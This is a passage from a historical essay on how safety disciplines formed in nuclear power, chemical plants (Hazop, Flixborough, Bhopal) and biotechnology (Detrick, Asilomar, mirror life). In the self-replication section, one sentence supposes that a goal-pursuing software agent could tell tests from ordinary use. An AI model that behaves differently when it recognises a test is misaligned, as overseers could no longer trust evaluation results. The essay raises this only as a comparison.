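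Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission and gave regulation to a separate agency, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The new agency's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, far higher than the one in a million that officials were used to. The team also found that the greatest dangers were small leaks, human error and common-cause failures, rather than the huge pipe break on which designers had concentrated. It expected most core melts to kill nobody.

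The executive summary presented the results as much more certain than these methods justified. It compared reactors with fires, air crashes and earthquakes, and concluded that 100 reactors were about as likely to kill 1,000 people as meteors were. It gave the uncertainty in its probabilities as roughly a factor of five in either direction. Many of the figures for other disasters came from historical records, but the reactor figures came from a model that nobody had checked against a real meltdown.

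The Union of Concerned Scientists (2019), a campaigning group, objected that nuclear risk assessments assume far fewer mistakes by plant workers than experience shows. In 1978, a panel of seven experts led by the physicist Harold Lewis reviewed the Reactor Safety Study and also found that the study had not dealt properly with human error, fires and earthquakes. The panel could not say whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low, but concluded that the study had "greatly understated" their uncertainty. It blamed thin data, questionable statistics and the difficulty of quantifying common-cause failures.

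In its January 1979 policy statement, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary and said it did not consider the overall risk figure reliable. It still supported wider use of the method, because the panel had praised the fault trees and event trees as the best tools available.

### Three Mile Island and the revival

Ten weeks later, on 28 March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. A pump in the secondary cooling system failed, and a maintenance error kept the backup pumps from delivering water. Pressure rose and a relief valve opened, as it should have, but then stuck open. The control panel indicated that the valve had closed, so the operators did not realise that the reactor was losing coolant through it. They later shut down pumps that the core needed.

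This was a small leak made worse by human error, the kind of accident that Rasmussen's team had warned about while regulators and designers were concentrating on large pipe breaks. The team had not predicted the exact sequence, and it had analysed a different reactor design. The containment building held, so little radiation escaped.

The accident revived interest in probabilistic risk assessment, which had been discredited. Saul Levine, who had run the study day to day and now headed research at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, was already planning work to fill the study's gaps. New projects examined human error, fires and earthquakes. By 1984 the commission had issued draft guidance on using risk assessments in regulation, and the General Accounting Office's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* called the method an "emerging aid". In 1995 the commission adopted a formal policy that encouraged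 using the method in all regulatory matters that the data could support, alongside the older rules on barriers and design-basis accidents.

Three Mile Island therefore cannot explain how probabilistic risk assessment began, but it largely explains why regulators kept it. Nuclear utilities also had something to learn. Leveson quotes the president of the company that owned the plant, who thought poor feedback from operating experience had left it vulnerable.

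Later in 1979 the utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect their plants and share such experience. Its teams, which include staff from other companies, watch a plant's crew at work and report to the plant's managers. The companies had good reason to police one another, because a serious accident at one plant could turn the public and the government against all of them. The institute keeps its plant reports confidential, so outsiders cannot easily judge how much it has improved safety.

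### Can experience check the numbers?

Critics have long objected that nobody can verify the results of probabilistic risk assessment. When the Reactor Safety Study appeared, American reactors had run for about 200 reactor-years without a core melt. At 95 per cent confidence, that record showed only that the melt rate was below about 1 in 67 per reactor-year. Confirming a rate below 1 in 20,000 would take about 60,000 reactor-years without a melt, or 600 years with 100 reactors. Regulators had also discussed a target of 1 in 10 million for individual types of accident, which would take far longer to check.

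The reply is that the parts of a reactor fail often enough to study. Pumps stick, valves leak and operators make mistakes every year, and a fault tree can combine records of these failures into an estimate for an accident that has never happened. This is a good answer for the parts, but it does not verify the tree, which may leave out a cause or treat two failures as independent when they are not. In the pump example, the failure rate of each pump was correct, but one wrong assumption made the system look ten times safer than it was. Rasmussen's team acknowledged that it could not prove it had included every accident.

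A more modest defence is that the calculation helps engineers find weak points, even if the total is wrong. The accident at Three Mile Island supports this, since small leaks did turn out to deserve more attention. Robert Budnitz, who served on the 1978 panel and later directed the commission's research, went further and judged the study's frequencies "more or less right". An assessment in 1990, using 15 more years of data, reached similar results but found the plants somewhat safer. However, this was partly a comparison between two models, and it could not make up for the shortage of reactor operating experience.

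Leveson points out that reactor designs change slowly, so lessons from small failures remain useful for a long time. Missile and spacecraft designs kept changing, so their engineers could learn less from past failures. System safety therefore put more weight on finding hazards early than on calculating their probability, because engineers seldom had reliable figures when they made the important design decisions. NASA tried numerical fault trees in the 1960s, but the uncertainties were so large that it began to move away from them at about the time the nuclear industry was adopting them.

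## Chemical plants

Chemical companies developed process safety largely with their own money, whereas governments paid for much of the early safety work on missiles and nuclear reactors. Much of the early work on process safety took place at Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI), then Britain's largest chemical company. ICI had decades of operating experience, but in the 1960s its plants were growing so fast that experience with older plants was a poor guide to new ones.

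### Why injury rates missed the danger

ICI paid close attention to its lost-time accident rate, which counts injuries that keep people off work. Most of these injuries came from slips, falls and hand tools. A tank holding hundreds of tonnes of flammable liquid doesn't affect the rate unless a leak injures someone, so a plant can have a low rate and still hold enough material to destroy a neighbourhood.

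Between 1960 and 1969, ICI's fatal accident rate from fires, explosions and toxic leaks rose from about 1.4 to 4 deaths per 100 million working hours (roughly the working lifetimes of 1,000 people), while its lost-time rate stayed low (Kletz, *How We Changed the Safety Culture*, 2006). Trevor Kletz, a chemist who spent his career at the company, thought the main reason was probably that newer plants were larger and ran at higher temperatures, so leaks did more damage.

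Such a rise is hard to notice. In a division of 10,000 people who each work 2,000 hours a year, a rate of 1.4 means about one death every three and a half years, and a rate of 4 means four deaths every five years. People in each major division treated their first serious fire or explosion as an isolated event. They had a few doubts after the second, and became convinced that something was fundamentally wrong only after the third.

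ICI's safety staff were badly placed to spot the problem earlier, because the company had left safety to elderly foremen, retired army officers and graduates in non-technical subjects. According to Flavell-While's *Trevor Kletz*, Kletz became a part-time safety officer in 1955 and found the subject dull because it covered little more than protective clothing and obvious mechanical hazards.

### Company methods before the famous disasters

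Some precautions against explosions are much older than the discipline. Kerin (2015), in *The evolution of process safety standards and legislation following landmark events*, traces them to the gunpowder works E. I. du Pont built in the early 1800s, with safe distances between buildings. A lasting field began to form only in the 1960s. The annual Loss Prevention Symposium of the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE) began in about 1967, counting back from the 59th in 2025 (AIChE, *CCPS Celebrates 40 Years at Global Congress on Process Safety*, 2025). Kletz attended for many years and thought the Americans were well ahead of ICI at first.

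ICI's best-known contribution was the hazard and operability study, or Hazop, in which a team searches a plant's design for ways it could go wrong. Rausand (2005) dates its origins to 1963, and Crawley's *HAZOP, Yesterday, Today, Tomorrow* (2018) to 1964. Ken Gee, a production manager, took a technique for questioning management decisions and applied it to the design of a new phenol plant. C&I's *Safety first* (2016) describes how three people met three days a week for four months to look for possible departures from the intended process and work out their consequences.

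The method was meant to save money as well as improve safety. Crawley links its development to expensive failures, including a plant that took about three years to reach full capacity and another that ICI abandoned within six months of starting it up. Finding design faults on paper could prevent such losses, which helps explain why a company would pay for the work without a law requiring it.

Fires then killed people in Kletz's division in 1965, 1966 and 1967. The division's board decided that the safety job needed somebody who understood the technology, and Kletz took it on 1 January 1968 after 16 years in production. His team never had more than eight members, including secretaries.

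To set priorities, Kletz estimated the fatal accident rate for people doing each hazardous job and dealt with the highest rates first. He called this hazard analysis. Britain's Atomic Energy Authority had already used the approach. Where ICI had too little accident data, his team sometimes worked from the failure rates of components, as reactor engineers did with fault trees. He thought the method's most serious weakness was that analysts could calculate some risks more and more accurately while overlooking greater ones, so he encouraged them to use Hazop to find the hazards first.

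Kletz also started a monthly safety newsletter in 1968. It went to about 30 colleagues at first and to about 2,500 readers by the mid-1970s, many of them at other companies. His *Safety Newsletter Introduction* gives several reasons why ICI let him describe its accidents to competitors. He saw a moral duty to share the information, ICI wanted its rivals to spend as much on safety as it did, and the public blamed the whole industry when one company performed badly. Nuclear utilities had a similar reason to police one another after Three Mile Island.

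This work went beyond one division. According to IChemE's *ICI leadership in process safety in Australia 1976 to 1996*, ICI engineers modelled possible ammonia leaks from a 12,000-tonne tank in Australia for a project that opened in 1969. They used the results to plan for emergencies in the surrounding area.

### A hazard study of one feed line

A Hazop team usually has five to eight members, including the plant's designers, the people who will run it and an independent chair. The team goes through the drawings pipe by pipe. The designer explains what should happen in a pipe, and the chair combines a guide word such as "no", "more" or "reverse" with a property such as flow. The team asks what could cause that change, what harm it could do and whether the existing safeguards are good enough. If they are not, the team records the problem and names someone to solve it.

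The New South Wales Department of Planning's *HAZOP Guidelines* (2011) include a worked example for an imaginary refinery that recovers kerosene from used solvent. A feed line carries the dirty kerosene into a column, where a heater boils it. The entries for "no" and "more" below come from that example, and the entry for "reverse" applies a real accident from Kletz's newsletter to the same line.

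| Guide word | Possible cause | Consequence | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| No flow | The feed pump fails or a valve jams | The liquid level in the column falls and the temperature rises | Rely on the heater's controls, with a separate alarm that cuts off the fuel if the column gets too hot |
| More flow | The flow controller fails | Liquid floods the pipe from the heater and the column stops working | Fit an independent high-flow alarm |
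| Reverse flow | The pump stops and a non-return valve fails | Material from the column flows back up the feed line | Inspect the valve regularly and consider adding a second of a different type |

A non-return valve should let material through in only one direction. In a real accident that Kletz retells in *Accidents of the Next 15 Years?* (2008), one failed when a pump stopped. Gas at about 25 times atmospheric pressure flowed back up a liquid line and spun the pump and its motor backwards at high speed, damaging the motor beyond repair.

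The guidelines' entry for reverse flow concerns the condenser, which cools the kerosene vapour back into liquid. After a shutdown, the column cools and can suck in air through the condenser's vent. When the plant starts again, the air and kerosene vapour may form an explosive mixture. This can happen even when every component works properly, so a list of component failure rates would not reveal it. The team recommended investigating further, and a later analysis led the designers to add a steady supply of nitrogen to keep air out.

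The results depend heavily on who takes part. Crawley recalls that in the 1980s many chairs had only a few days' experience of the method, and that people tended to treat the study as finished before anyone had recorded how the agreed changes turned out.

### Flixborough and inherently safer design

On Saturday 1 June 1974 an explosion destroyed Nypro's chemical plant near the English village of Flixborough. The plant made an ingredient of nylon. The official inquiry, the Department of Employment's *The Flixborough disaster* (1975), counted 28 people killed, all of them working on the site and 18 of them in the control room. More people would have been at work on a weekday. An early survey found damage to 1,821 houses and 167 shops and factories.

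Two months earlier, one of the plant's six reactors had cracked. Managers removed it and had a pipe built to connect the reactors on either side. *Flixborough 50 Years On* (Turney, 2024) recounts that the fitters drew the pipe in chalk on the workshop floor and supported it on scaffolding. Nobody calculated the forces on the pipe. The site's mechanical engineer had left, and the company had not replaced him. When the pipe gave way, hot cyclohexane, a liquid about as flammable as petrol, escaped and formed a cloud that ignited.

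Turney notes that Nypro had a good reputation for personal safety. The most direct lesson of the Flixborough disaster was that engineers should check every modification as carefully as the original design. ICI had already seen the need for a system to do this, but the disaster made it more urgent.

Kletz thought that the inquiry, which had deliberately limited itself to immediate lessons, had missed the most important one. He asked why the plant held so much cyclohexane. Only about 6 per cent of it reacted on each pass through the reactors, so to convert one tonne, the plant had to send nearly 17 tonnes through (1 ÷ 0.06) and recover and recycle almost 16. This was partly why it held several hundred tonnes of flammable material. If half the cyclohexane had reacted on each pass, the plant would have had to send through only two tonnes for each tonne converted, and could probably have held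 far less.

Checking modifications might have prevented that particular pipe from failing, but a smaller stock limits the explosion whatever causes the leak. Kletz summed this up in the title of a 1978 article, "What you don't have, can't leak". His approach, called inherently safer design, has four principles:

- keep smaller amounts of hazardous material;
- replace it with something less hazardous;
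- use it under milder conditions or in a safer form;
- design the plant so that failures do less damage, without relying on added protective equipment.

The Air Force's 1962 missile specification had also put eliminating a hazard ahead of adding safety devices. Kletz applied the same priority to the choice of chemical process, where it was harder to follow. Engineers can add an alarm to a nearly finished design, but they may have to start again to reduce the stock of hazardous material. Kletz recommended eliminating hazards only where it was reasonably practicable, and found it much harder to win acceptance for this approach than for Hazop. In *Inherently Safer Plants* he described the industry as slow to adopt it.

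According to ARIA, the French government's accident database, the Flixborough site also held 50 times the authorised quantity of hazardous products, an excess that could be recognised without a better design principle.

### Seveso and Bhopal

On 10 July 1976 a reactor at a chemical works in Seveso, Italy, overheated and released a cloud containing dioxin, a highly toxic by-product. Kerin reports that more than 400 local people needed treatment for chemical burns and that the cloud contaminated about 17 square kilometres, but lists no deaths. *The Evolution of Process Safety* (Mannan, Reyes-Valdes and colleagues, 2016) reports that the authorities had more than 80,000 animals killed to limit further contamination.

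The disaster at Bhopal, India, was far deadlier. On the night of 2 December 1984, water entered a tank of methyl isocyanate, a toxic ingredient of pesticides, at a plant run by a subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide. The reaction heated the tank, and over about two hours 28 tons of gas escaped into a crowded neighbourhood where people were asleep. AIChE's *The Bhopal Gas Tragedy* (2024) estimates that 5,000 people died within 48 hours and that lingering effects may have caused up to 20,000 deaths. Mannan and colleagues give a range of 3,000 to 20,000. Much of the difference depends on whether the count includes later deaths.

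Bhopal strengthened Kletz's argument. The plant had refrigeration to keep the tank cool, a scrubber to clean escaping gas and a flare to burn it. Kerin reports that before the leak the refrigeration was off, the scrubber was on standby and the flare was disconnected. The plant also did not need to store the chemical, which it could have used as it was made. Union Carbide and other companies greatly reduced their stocks of such chemicals afterwards.

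### Laws, journals and university centres

The British government announced an expert committee on major hazards less than four weeks after Flixborough. Regulations took another ten years. By then the European Community had adopted the Seveso Directive of 1982, which required companies to show how they would operate hazardous plants safely. A 1987 amendment, made in response to Bhopal, covered the storage of dangerous substances, and later versions added inspections and planning rules for the land around plants.

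In February 1985, two months after Bhopal, industry leaders asked AIChE to lead a joint effort to eliminate catastrophic accidents. AIChE founded the Center for Chemical Process Safety on 25 March. The centre's first book was a guide to methods for evaluating hazards.

The United States was slower to regulate chemical plants. An explosion at a Phillips plant in Pasadena, Texas, killed 23 workers in 1989, and the following year Congress passed a law ordering two federal agencies to write rules for hazardous plants, which they did in 1992 and 1996. The law also created the Chemical Safety Board, which investigates accidents and began work in 1998. Bhopal and the Phillips explosion probably both contributed to these changes, though Kerin credits Bhopal with triggering them and Mannan and colleagues put more weight on the Phillips explosion.

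*Stories to keep us safe* (Macleod, 2020) describes how the Institution of Chemical Engineers in Britain has published accident reports in its *Loss Prevention Bulletin* for about five decades. The institution also publishes a research journal, *Process Safety and Environmental Protection*.

Companies did almost all process safety research until the late 1980s, and Mannan and colleagues report that academics saw little intellectual challenge in the subject. In 1995 Michael O'Connor founded the Mary Kay O'Connor Process Safety Center at Texas A&M University in memory of his wife, an operations superintendent who had died in the Phillips explosion. According to its *History*, the center has supported the education of more than 3,000 chemical engineering students. But ordinary training still left room for a specialist field. After a reactor explosion killed four people in Florida in 2007, the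 Chemical Safety Board found that accredited chemical engineering degrees did not have to cover process safety.

### What the disasters caused

Mannan and colleagues say process safety began in the early 1970s and developed because of catastrophic accidents. Such accidents explain the field's institutions better than its methods. When the Flixborough plant exploded, ICI had been developing Hazop for about ten years, Kletz had held his job for six, and American engineers had a regular conference on loss prevention.

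Less famous accidents did play a part. The fatal fires of 1965 to 1967 led directly to Kletz's appointment, and his team's methods then spread. But the phenol plant study came before those fires, so they cannot explain why Hazop began. Larger plants and the cost of failed designs are better explanations.

The famous disasters created demand for methods that already existed. ICI tutors taught the first Hazop course outside the company in 1974, shortly after Flixborough, and every place was taken. According to *Experimental methods in chemical engineering* (Mocellin, 2022), industry adopted such methods on a massive scale because the disasters of the 1970s had increased public scrutiny.

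Australia had a national safety standard for major hazard plants from 1996, but no state had adopted it. In 1998 an explosion at Longford, Victoria, killed two workers and cut off most of the state's gas supply for about two weeks. Within two years Victoria had a regulation based on the standard.

Institutions also helped to preserve the methods, because even a method that works can disappear if it depends on one enthusiast. Some of Kletz's innovations at ICI gradually lapsed after he retired in 1982, and the newsletter ended when his successor left.

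### Has process safety made plants safer?

ICI's fatal accident rate from fires, explosions and toxic leaks fell from about 4 in 1969 to about 0.2 by the end of the 1970s. Deaths from other causes fell less, which suggests that process safety contributed to the decline beyond any general improvement in working conditions. But this is one company's record, reported by the man who led the work, and there is no similar company without a programme to compare it with.

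Turney has no doubt that the industry is much safer than it was 50 years ago, but notes that serious accidents still happen, sometimes for familiar reasons. Explosions killed 15 people at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005 and another 15 at a fertiliser depot in West, Texas, in 2013.

By 2025, more than 280 organisations were taking part in the work of the Center for Chemical Process Safety, which had published over 100 books. These figures measure how far the discipline has spread, though AIChE's anniversary account presents them as evidence of progress. Measuring the discipline's effect on safety would require accident rates adjusted for how much hazardous material companies handle, and a comparison of plants that use its methods well with those that do not.

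## Biotechnology

A microbe can multiply after it escapes, so a release too small to see may still cause an epidemic, whereas the harm from a chemical leak depends largely on how much material escapes. From the 1940s, staff at American military laboratories developed biosafety, the discipline that protects laboratory workers and the public from harm by biological agents, because their colleagues kept falling ill. In the 1970s, molecular biologists restricted their own experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different sources, although they knew of nobody it had harmed.

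### Infections at Camp Detrick

Laboratory infections are almost as old as bacteriology. According to *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories*, the earliest reported case dates from 1893, when a researcher accidentally injected himself with tetanus bacteria. By 1976 a series of surveys had collected 3,921 cases, and about 4 per cent of reported cases were fatal. The National Research Council's *Biosafety In The Laboratory* (1989) warns that hardly anyone had tried to count how many people were at risk, so these figures do not show how dangerous laboratory work was.

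Camp Detrick in Maryland was the centre of the US Army's research on biological weapons. *Pandora's Gamble* (2023) reports that more than 145 of its laboratory workers had confirmed infections between 1943 and 1950, and that no deaths were recorded. *Safety Program at Camp Detrick, 1944 to 1953*, a then-secret report by the camp's safety director, Arnold Wedum (1953), gave rates for several diseases. Six of the 13 people who worked with glanders, a disease of horses, caught it within a year. During the war, 15 per cent of the 113 people who had any contact with brucella bacteria developed acute brucellosis, and one of them had more than ten relapses and lasting brain damage.

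Bacteriologists had borrowed most of their equipment from chemists, who could usually ignore a trace of mist from a flask. But three Detrick workers caught brucellosis after inhaling an estimated 8 to 66 bacteria each. People in many laboratories considered infection inevitable, but Wedum's staff did not.

Nearly all the victims were employees, but two were workers' wives. One apparently caught psittacosis, a lung disease carried by birds, from her husband. The other had Q fever, although her husband had not been ill.

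### How biosafety became a profession

Detrick's main protection was the ventilated safety cabinet, which draws air away from the worker and cleans it before releasing it. The strictest type, Class III, is a completely closed box that workers reach into through attached gloves. Wedum concluded that only this type would contain anthrax, whose spores survive for a long time. But the gloves were hard to standardise, and objects left the box through a disinfectant bath that could not kill the spores in a reasonable time.

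Infections that put people in hospital peaked at 28 in 1951, when cabinets were becoming common, and fell to 22 in 1952. The contrast between buildings is better evidence of the cabinets' effect than this small drop. Everyone in one well-equipped building worked with brucella throughout 1952 without a single case, while infections continued with "monotonous regularity" in buildings that had few cabinets or none. The buildings also differed in the microbes they handled and the quality of supervision, so the cabinets may not explain the whole difference. At a 1960 conference, Detrick's safety staff attributed a later fall in illness to better vaccines.

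The safety staff also learned by repeating accidents under controlled conditions. After a dropped glass dish infected five people with tularemia, the staff dropped 20 similar dishes containing a stand-in bacterium and found it in the air 70 feet away. Plastic dishes released less, so the laboratory switched to them. *A History of the American Biological Safety Association* describes the episode; Barbeito and Kruse, who wrote it, had both worked at the laboratory.

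The first Biological Safety Conference was held at Detrick on 18 April 1955. It drew 14 people from three Army laboratories, all of whom needed a secret clearance to attend. By 1964 the conference had dropped classified material, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, sent representatives for the first time. In the same year Briggs Phillips of Detrick received the first doctorate in microbiological safety, from New York University. A later instalment of Kruse and Barbeito's *A History of the American Biological Safety Association* reports that universities, hospitals and companies were taking part by 1966. The meetings grew into the association. Everett Hanel, who had spoken at the first conference, was its president from 1983 to 1985.

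Biosafety had independent posts too. Detrick's safety division employed 25 to 30 people in 1955, and Wedum had the authority to stop dangerous work. He called using it a "hard choice" because the means to make the work safer often existed but had not been installed. The field therefore acquired all five signs of a safety discipline without a famous disaster. A steady run of illnesses that staff could learn from seems to have been enough once an employer was willing to pay. The Army had unusual reasons to pay because it needed people to handle large quantities of very infectious microbes.

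### What biologists feared from recombinant DNA

By the early 1970s biologists could use enzymes to cut DNA from two species and join the pieces. If they attached a gene to a plasmid, a small loop of DNA that bacteria copy, and put the plasmid into a bacterium, the bacterium would copy the gene every time it divided.

Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was joining DNA from a bacterial virus to DNA from SV40, a monkey virus linked to tumours. He discussed the hazards with about 80 people at a summer school in Sicily in 1971, according to *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*. Robert Pollack, a biologist at Cold Spring Harbor in New York, objected that tumour genes might get into bacteria and infect laboratory workers. Berg could not rule this out, so he postponed further experiments. He also worried about his fellow biochemists, many of whom treated viruses as chemical reagents and had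 never learned the ordinary precautions of microbiology, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

In 1973 other researchers put a gene for antibiotic resistance into the bacterium *Escherichia coli*, and it worked there. Scientists at a conference that summer asked the National Academy of Sciences to look into the risks, and the academy turned to Berg. His committee published its answer as a letter in *Science* on 26 July 1974: Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, set out a chain of events that nobody had observed but nobody could exclude:

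1. Researchers put a new gene into *E. coli*, a species that commonly lives in the human gut.
2. The altered bacteria escape and settle in people.
3. They pass the gene to other bacteria, including some that cause disease.
4. The gene spreads among people, animals or plants, with effects that nobody can predict.

The 11 signatories acknowledged that they were judging "potential rather than demonstrated risk". They asked scientists everywhere to postpone experiments that would give bacteria new toxin genes or new antibiotic resistance, or that would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself in bacteria. They also requested an international meeting and an NIH committee to assess the hazards and write guidelines. The pause was voluntary, but the National Library of Medicine says scientists observed it universally.

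### Asilomar and the matching of containment to risk

About 150 scientists, a few lawyers and 16 journalists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975. Most of the scientists agreed that recombinant DNA research should resume under safeguards. The organisers' *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out two principles. Scientists should plan containment as part of every experiment, and its strength should match the estimated risk as closely as possible. Because the first estimates would be partly guesswork, precautions should start strict and change as knowledge improved.

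| Estimated risk | Typical experiment | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Laboratory coats, no eating or drinking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | Joining DNA from bacteria that do not normally exchange genes | No sucking liquids into pipettes by mouth, restricted access, safety cabinets for work that creates mists |
| Moderate | Putting genes from animal viruses into bacteria | Air pressure that keeps microbes in, gloves, bacteria that grow poorly outside the laboratory |
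| High | Work that could produce an organism causing severe disease or ecological damage | Airlocks, showers on leaving, treatment of air and waste, rigorously tested weakened bacteria |

The conference also advised against some experiments for the time being, including copying genes from highly dangerous microbes and growing more than 10 litres of bacteria able to make harmful products.

Laboratories that handled infectious diseases already used most of the physical precautions. The newer idea was to weaken the bacteria so that they could hardly survive outside the laboratory. This resembles the inherently safer design that Kletz later promoted for chemical plants.

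The NIH turned the principles into detailed guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines set four levels of physical containment, P1 to P4, and three levels of biological containment, EK1 to EK3. EK1 meant the ordinary laboratory strain of *E. coli*, K-12, which is unlikely to settle in the human gut. At EK2, no more than about one bacterium in 100 million could be expected to survive outside the laboratory. EK3 required feeding tests on animals to confirm this.

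Suppose a culture holds a billion bacteria per millilitre and, at EK2, about one in 100 million survives a spill. A 10-millilitre spill then leaves about 100 survivors and a 10-litre spill about 100,000, which is one reason for treating large cultures as riskier. The calculation does not show whether the survivors will die out or multiply.

### The guidelines relax

The NIH could enforce its guidelines by withholding money from the scientists it funded. Other federal agencies adopted them, and most companies followed them voluntarily. Between 1976 and 1979, members of Congress introduced at least twelve bills to regulate the research, but none passed.

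The guidelines soon proved too strict. Fredrickson, who ran the NIH at the time, wrote in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that they needed revision within six months. The molecular biologists who drafted them had not consulted enough experts on infection, who knew how unlikely it was that *E. coli* K-12 could become an epidemic germ. The first edition also had no procedure for changing the rules, so it stayed almost unchanged for two and a half years.

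A revised version of the NIH guidelines took effect in January 1979, exempting many experiments and lowering containment requirements for others. *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982) describes the further relaxations that followed. In July 1981 the NIH exempted research using *E. coli* K-12, the host in about 80 per cent of studies. Two prominent biologists proposed making the remaining rules a voluntary code, but in 1982 the advisory committee voted 17 to 3 for a version that stayed compulsory for institutions with NIH funding.

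Recombinant DNA did not lead to a separate safety profession. Research institutions set up biosafety committees to review experiments, and the 1979 revision of the rules gave the committees more of the responsibility. The new rules thus extended biosafety into university departments that had rarely needed it.

### Was Asilomar prudent?

Berg thought that early caution had helped the technology succeed. The pause was short, the rules gave researchers a common standard, and openness reassured much of the public. The National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* adds that three decades of research had not accidentally produced a new epidemic germ.

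That record could mean either that containment worked or that there was little to contain. If ordinary experiments with E. coli K-12 had been very dangerous, exempting most of them from special precautions should have made harm more likely. No harm appeared, which suggests that the original danger was small. This reasoning does not apply to experiments with toxin genes or highly dangerous microbes, which remained under tighter control.

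Others thought the scientists had frightened people over a hypothetical danger. In *Facts vs. Fears*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980) reported that leading researchers "quickly regretted" drawing public attention to it. The psychologists attributed the public's fear to the availability heuristic, the tendency to judge an event likely if it is easy to imagine. Discussing a remote risk makes it easier to imagine, so it seems more probable, whatever the evidence. They offered this as an illustration and reported no survey of how many researchers felt regret.

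In 1976 the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, warned that "something could crawl out of the laboratory, such as a Frankenstein", as Time's *Doomsday* reported. Fredrickson complained of "dangerous overreaction and exploitation". He still defended the original decision, because uncertainty about a risk justifies caution until there is evidence to judge it. Checking for a danger is reasonable even if the danger later proves small. A fairer criticism is that the checking was slow, since infection specialists could have supplied some of the answers in 1975.

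A third complaint is that the Asilomar statement dealt with accidental release but did not discuss deliberate use of the technique to cause harm. *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025) points out that the Biological Weapons Convention, a treaty banning such weapons, came into force on 26 March 1975, less than a month after the meeting. In 1982 the NIH's advisory committee declined to add a ban on using recombinant DNA for weapons because it thought the treaty already covered this. Its confidence in the treaty was misplaced, because the Soviet Union had joined while secretly running a large biological weapons programme.

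The Asilomar meeting also passed over wider ethical questions. *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks* shows that by the early 1970s the press was already full of talk about engineering human beings. Ordinary citizens had no say at the meeting, though Fredrickson later insisted on a public hearing before issuing the guidelines, which dismayed the committee that had drafted them. Events in Cambridge, Massachusetts, give some reason to think wider participation would not have stopped the research. Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology agreed to suspend work at level P3 while an eight-member citizens' board studied the matter. In February 1977 the city allowed the work under rules only slightly stricter than the NIH's.

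In the Boston area, the number of local laws on recombinant DNA grew even as fear of it faded. *Asilomar Goes Underground* attributes this partly to biotechnology companies and their investors, who welcomed predictable rules that academic scientists resented. The laws that lasted therefore reflected commercial interests as well as how dangerous people thought the research was.

### Self-replication as a form of autonomy

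Among older technologies, engineered microbes come closest to being autonomous, because an escaped bacterium can feed, multiply, pass genes to other bacteria and evolve. The 1974 letter raised this concern and specified "autonomously replicating" DNA in both kinds of experiment it proposed postponing.

Because germs replicate, the size of a release is a poor guide to the harm it causes. Suppose 100 people catch a laboratory germ and each infected person infects half a person on average. The outbreak ends after about 200 infections (100 + 50 + 25 and so on). If each infected person instead infects two others, a single case leads to 1,024 new cases in the tenth round (2¹⁰). A smaller release helps in both situations, but preventing an epidemic in the second requires that nothing infectious gets out.

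Bacteria resemble autonomous machines in their ability to spread and, to a lesser degree, to adapt. They adapt through random mutation and natural selection. They cannot work out how a filter operates, persuade a technician to open a door, or behave well because they have recognised a test. Researchers could therefore feed a weakened strain to animals and learn something about what would happen if it escaped, as long as conditions outside were similar and the strain had not changed. This kind of evidence could be less reliable for a software agent that can pursue a goal and distinguish a test from ordinary use.

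The timing of the recombinant DNA rules supports autonomy as an explanation, since fear of self-replication preceded and shaped them. But that fear was closely tied to unpredictability, because biologists said they could not foresee what the new combinations of DNA would do. Fear of runaway spread played a smaller role in biosafety at Detrick, where most victims fell ill from microbes they handled at work and the safety staff had to explain a growing number of cases.

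### Dangerous pathogens and mirror life

Biosafety still lacks a reliable count of accidents. CIDRAP's *Century-long analysis of biosafety incidents identifies strongest predictors of outbreaks, deaths* describes a study of 1,126 laboratory incidents from 1900 to 2025, which led to 148 outbreaks and 81 deaths. The surveys completed by 1976 imply about 157 deaths (4 per cent of 3,921). That is almost twice as many over a shorter period, so the new collection must be far from complete. Failing to kill a dangerous microbe before handling it was the type of accident most strongly linked to both outbreaks and deaths. Estimates based on so few deaths are probably imprecise, but the finding fits Detrick's trouble with anthrax spores.

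Much recent policy debate concerns research that could make a pathogen spread more easily or cause worse disease. Such work may help scientists prepare for natural epidemics, but an accident or deliberate misuse could start one. The United States introduced policies in 2014, 2017 and 2024. In May 2025, Executive Order 14292 suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and called for a new policy. *A possible turning point for research governance in the life sciences*, published that July, calls the earlier rules a patchwork and reports that institutions vary widely in how they interpret them and whether they can comply. Privately funded research had often fallen outside the rules, a gap Fredrickson had struggled with in the 1970s.

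Biologists have also raised concerns about mirror bacteria, which do not yet exist. Many molecules of life can take two forms that mirror each other like left and right hands, and living things mostly use one form of each. A mirror bacterium would be made of the opposite forms. In *Confronting risks of mirror life* (2024), Adamala and 37 colleagues warned that it might infect people, animals and plants while escaping much of their immune defence, which recognises microbes largely by molecular shape. Viruses that kill ordinary bacteria would probably be unable to infect it.

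One objection is that a mirror bacterium would starve, because most food in nature would have the wrong form. The group replied that it could live on nutrients that have no left or right form. They thought making such a cell was at least a decade away, and recommended that nobody try unless strong evidence emerged that it would be safe. Some of them had previously worked towards creating one.

In 1974 scientists postponed experiments they could already do. Within a few years they had tested weakened bacteria and relaxed the rules. That approach is harder to apply to mirror life, because the organism needed for a full test would be the hazard. Researchers can still check parts of the argument that mirror life is dangerous without making a living cell, for example by measuring how immune cells respond to mirror-image proteins.

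## Bridges and cars

Unlike recombinant DNA, bridges and cars had killed people for generations. Yet bridge building never produced a separate safety discipline, and cars had hardly any safety specialists until the mid-twentieth century. Both cases are evidence against the idea that a technology acquires a safety discipline because it does great harm.

### How bridge designers allow for error

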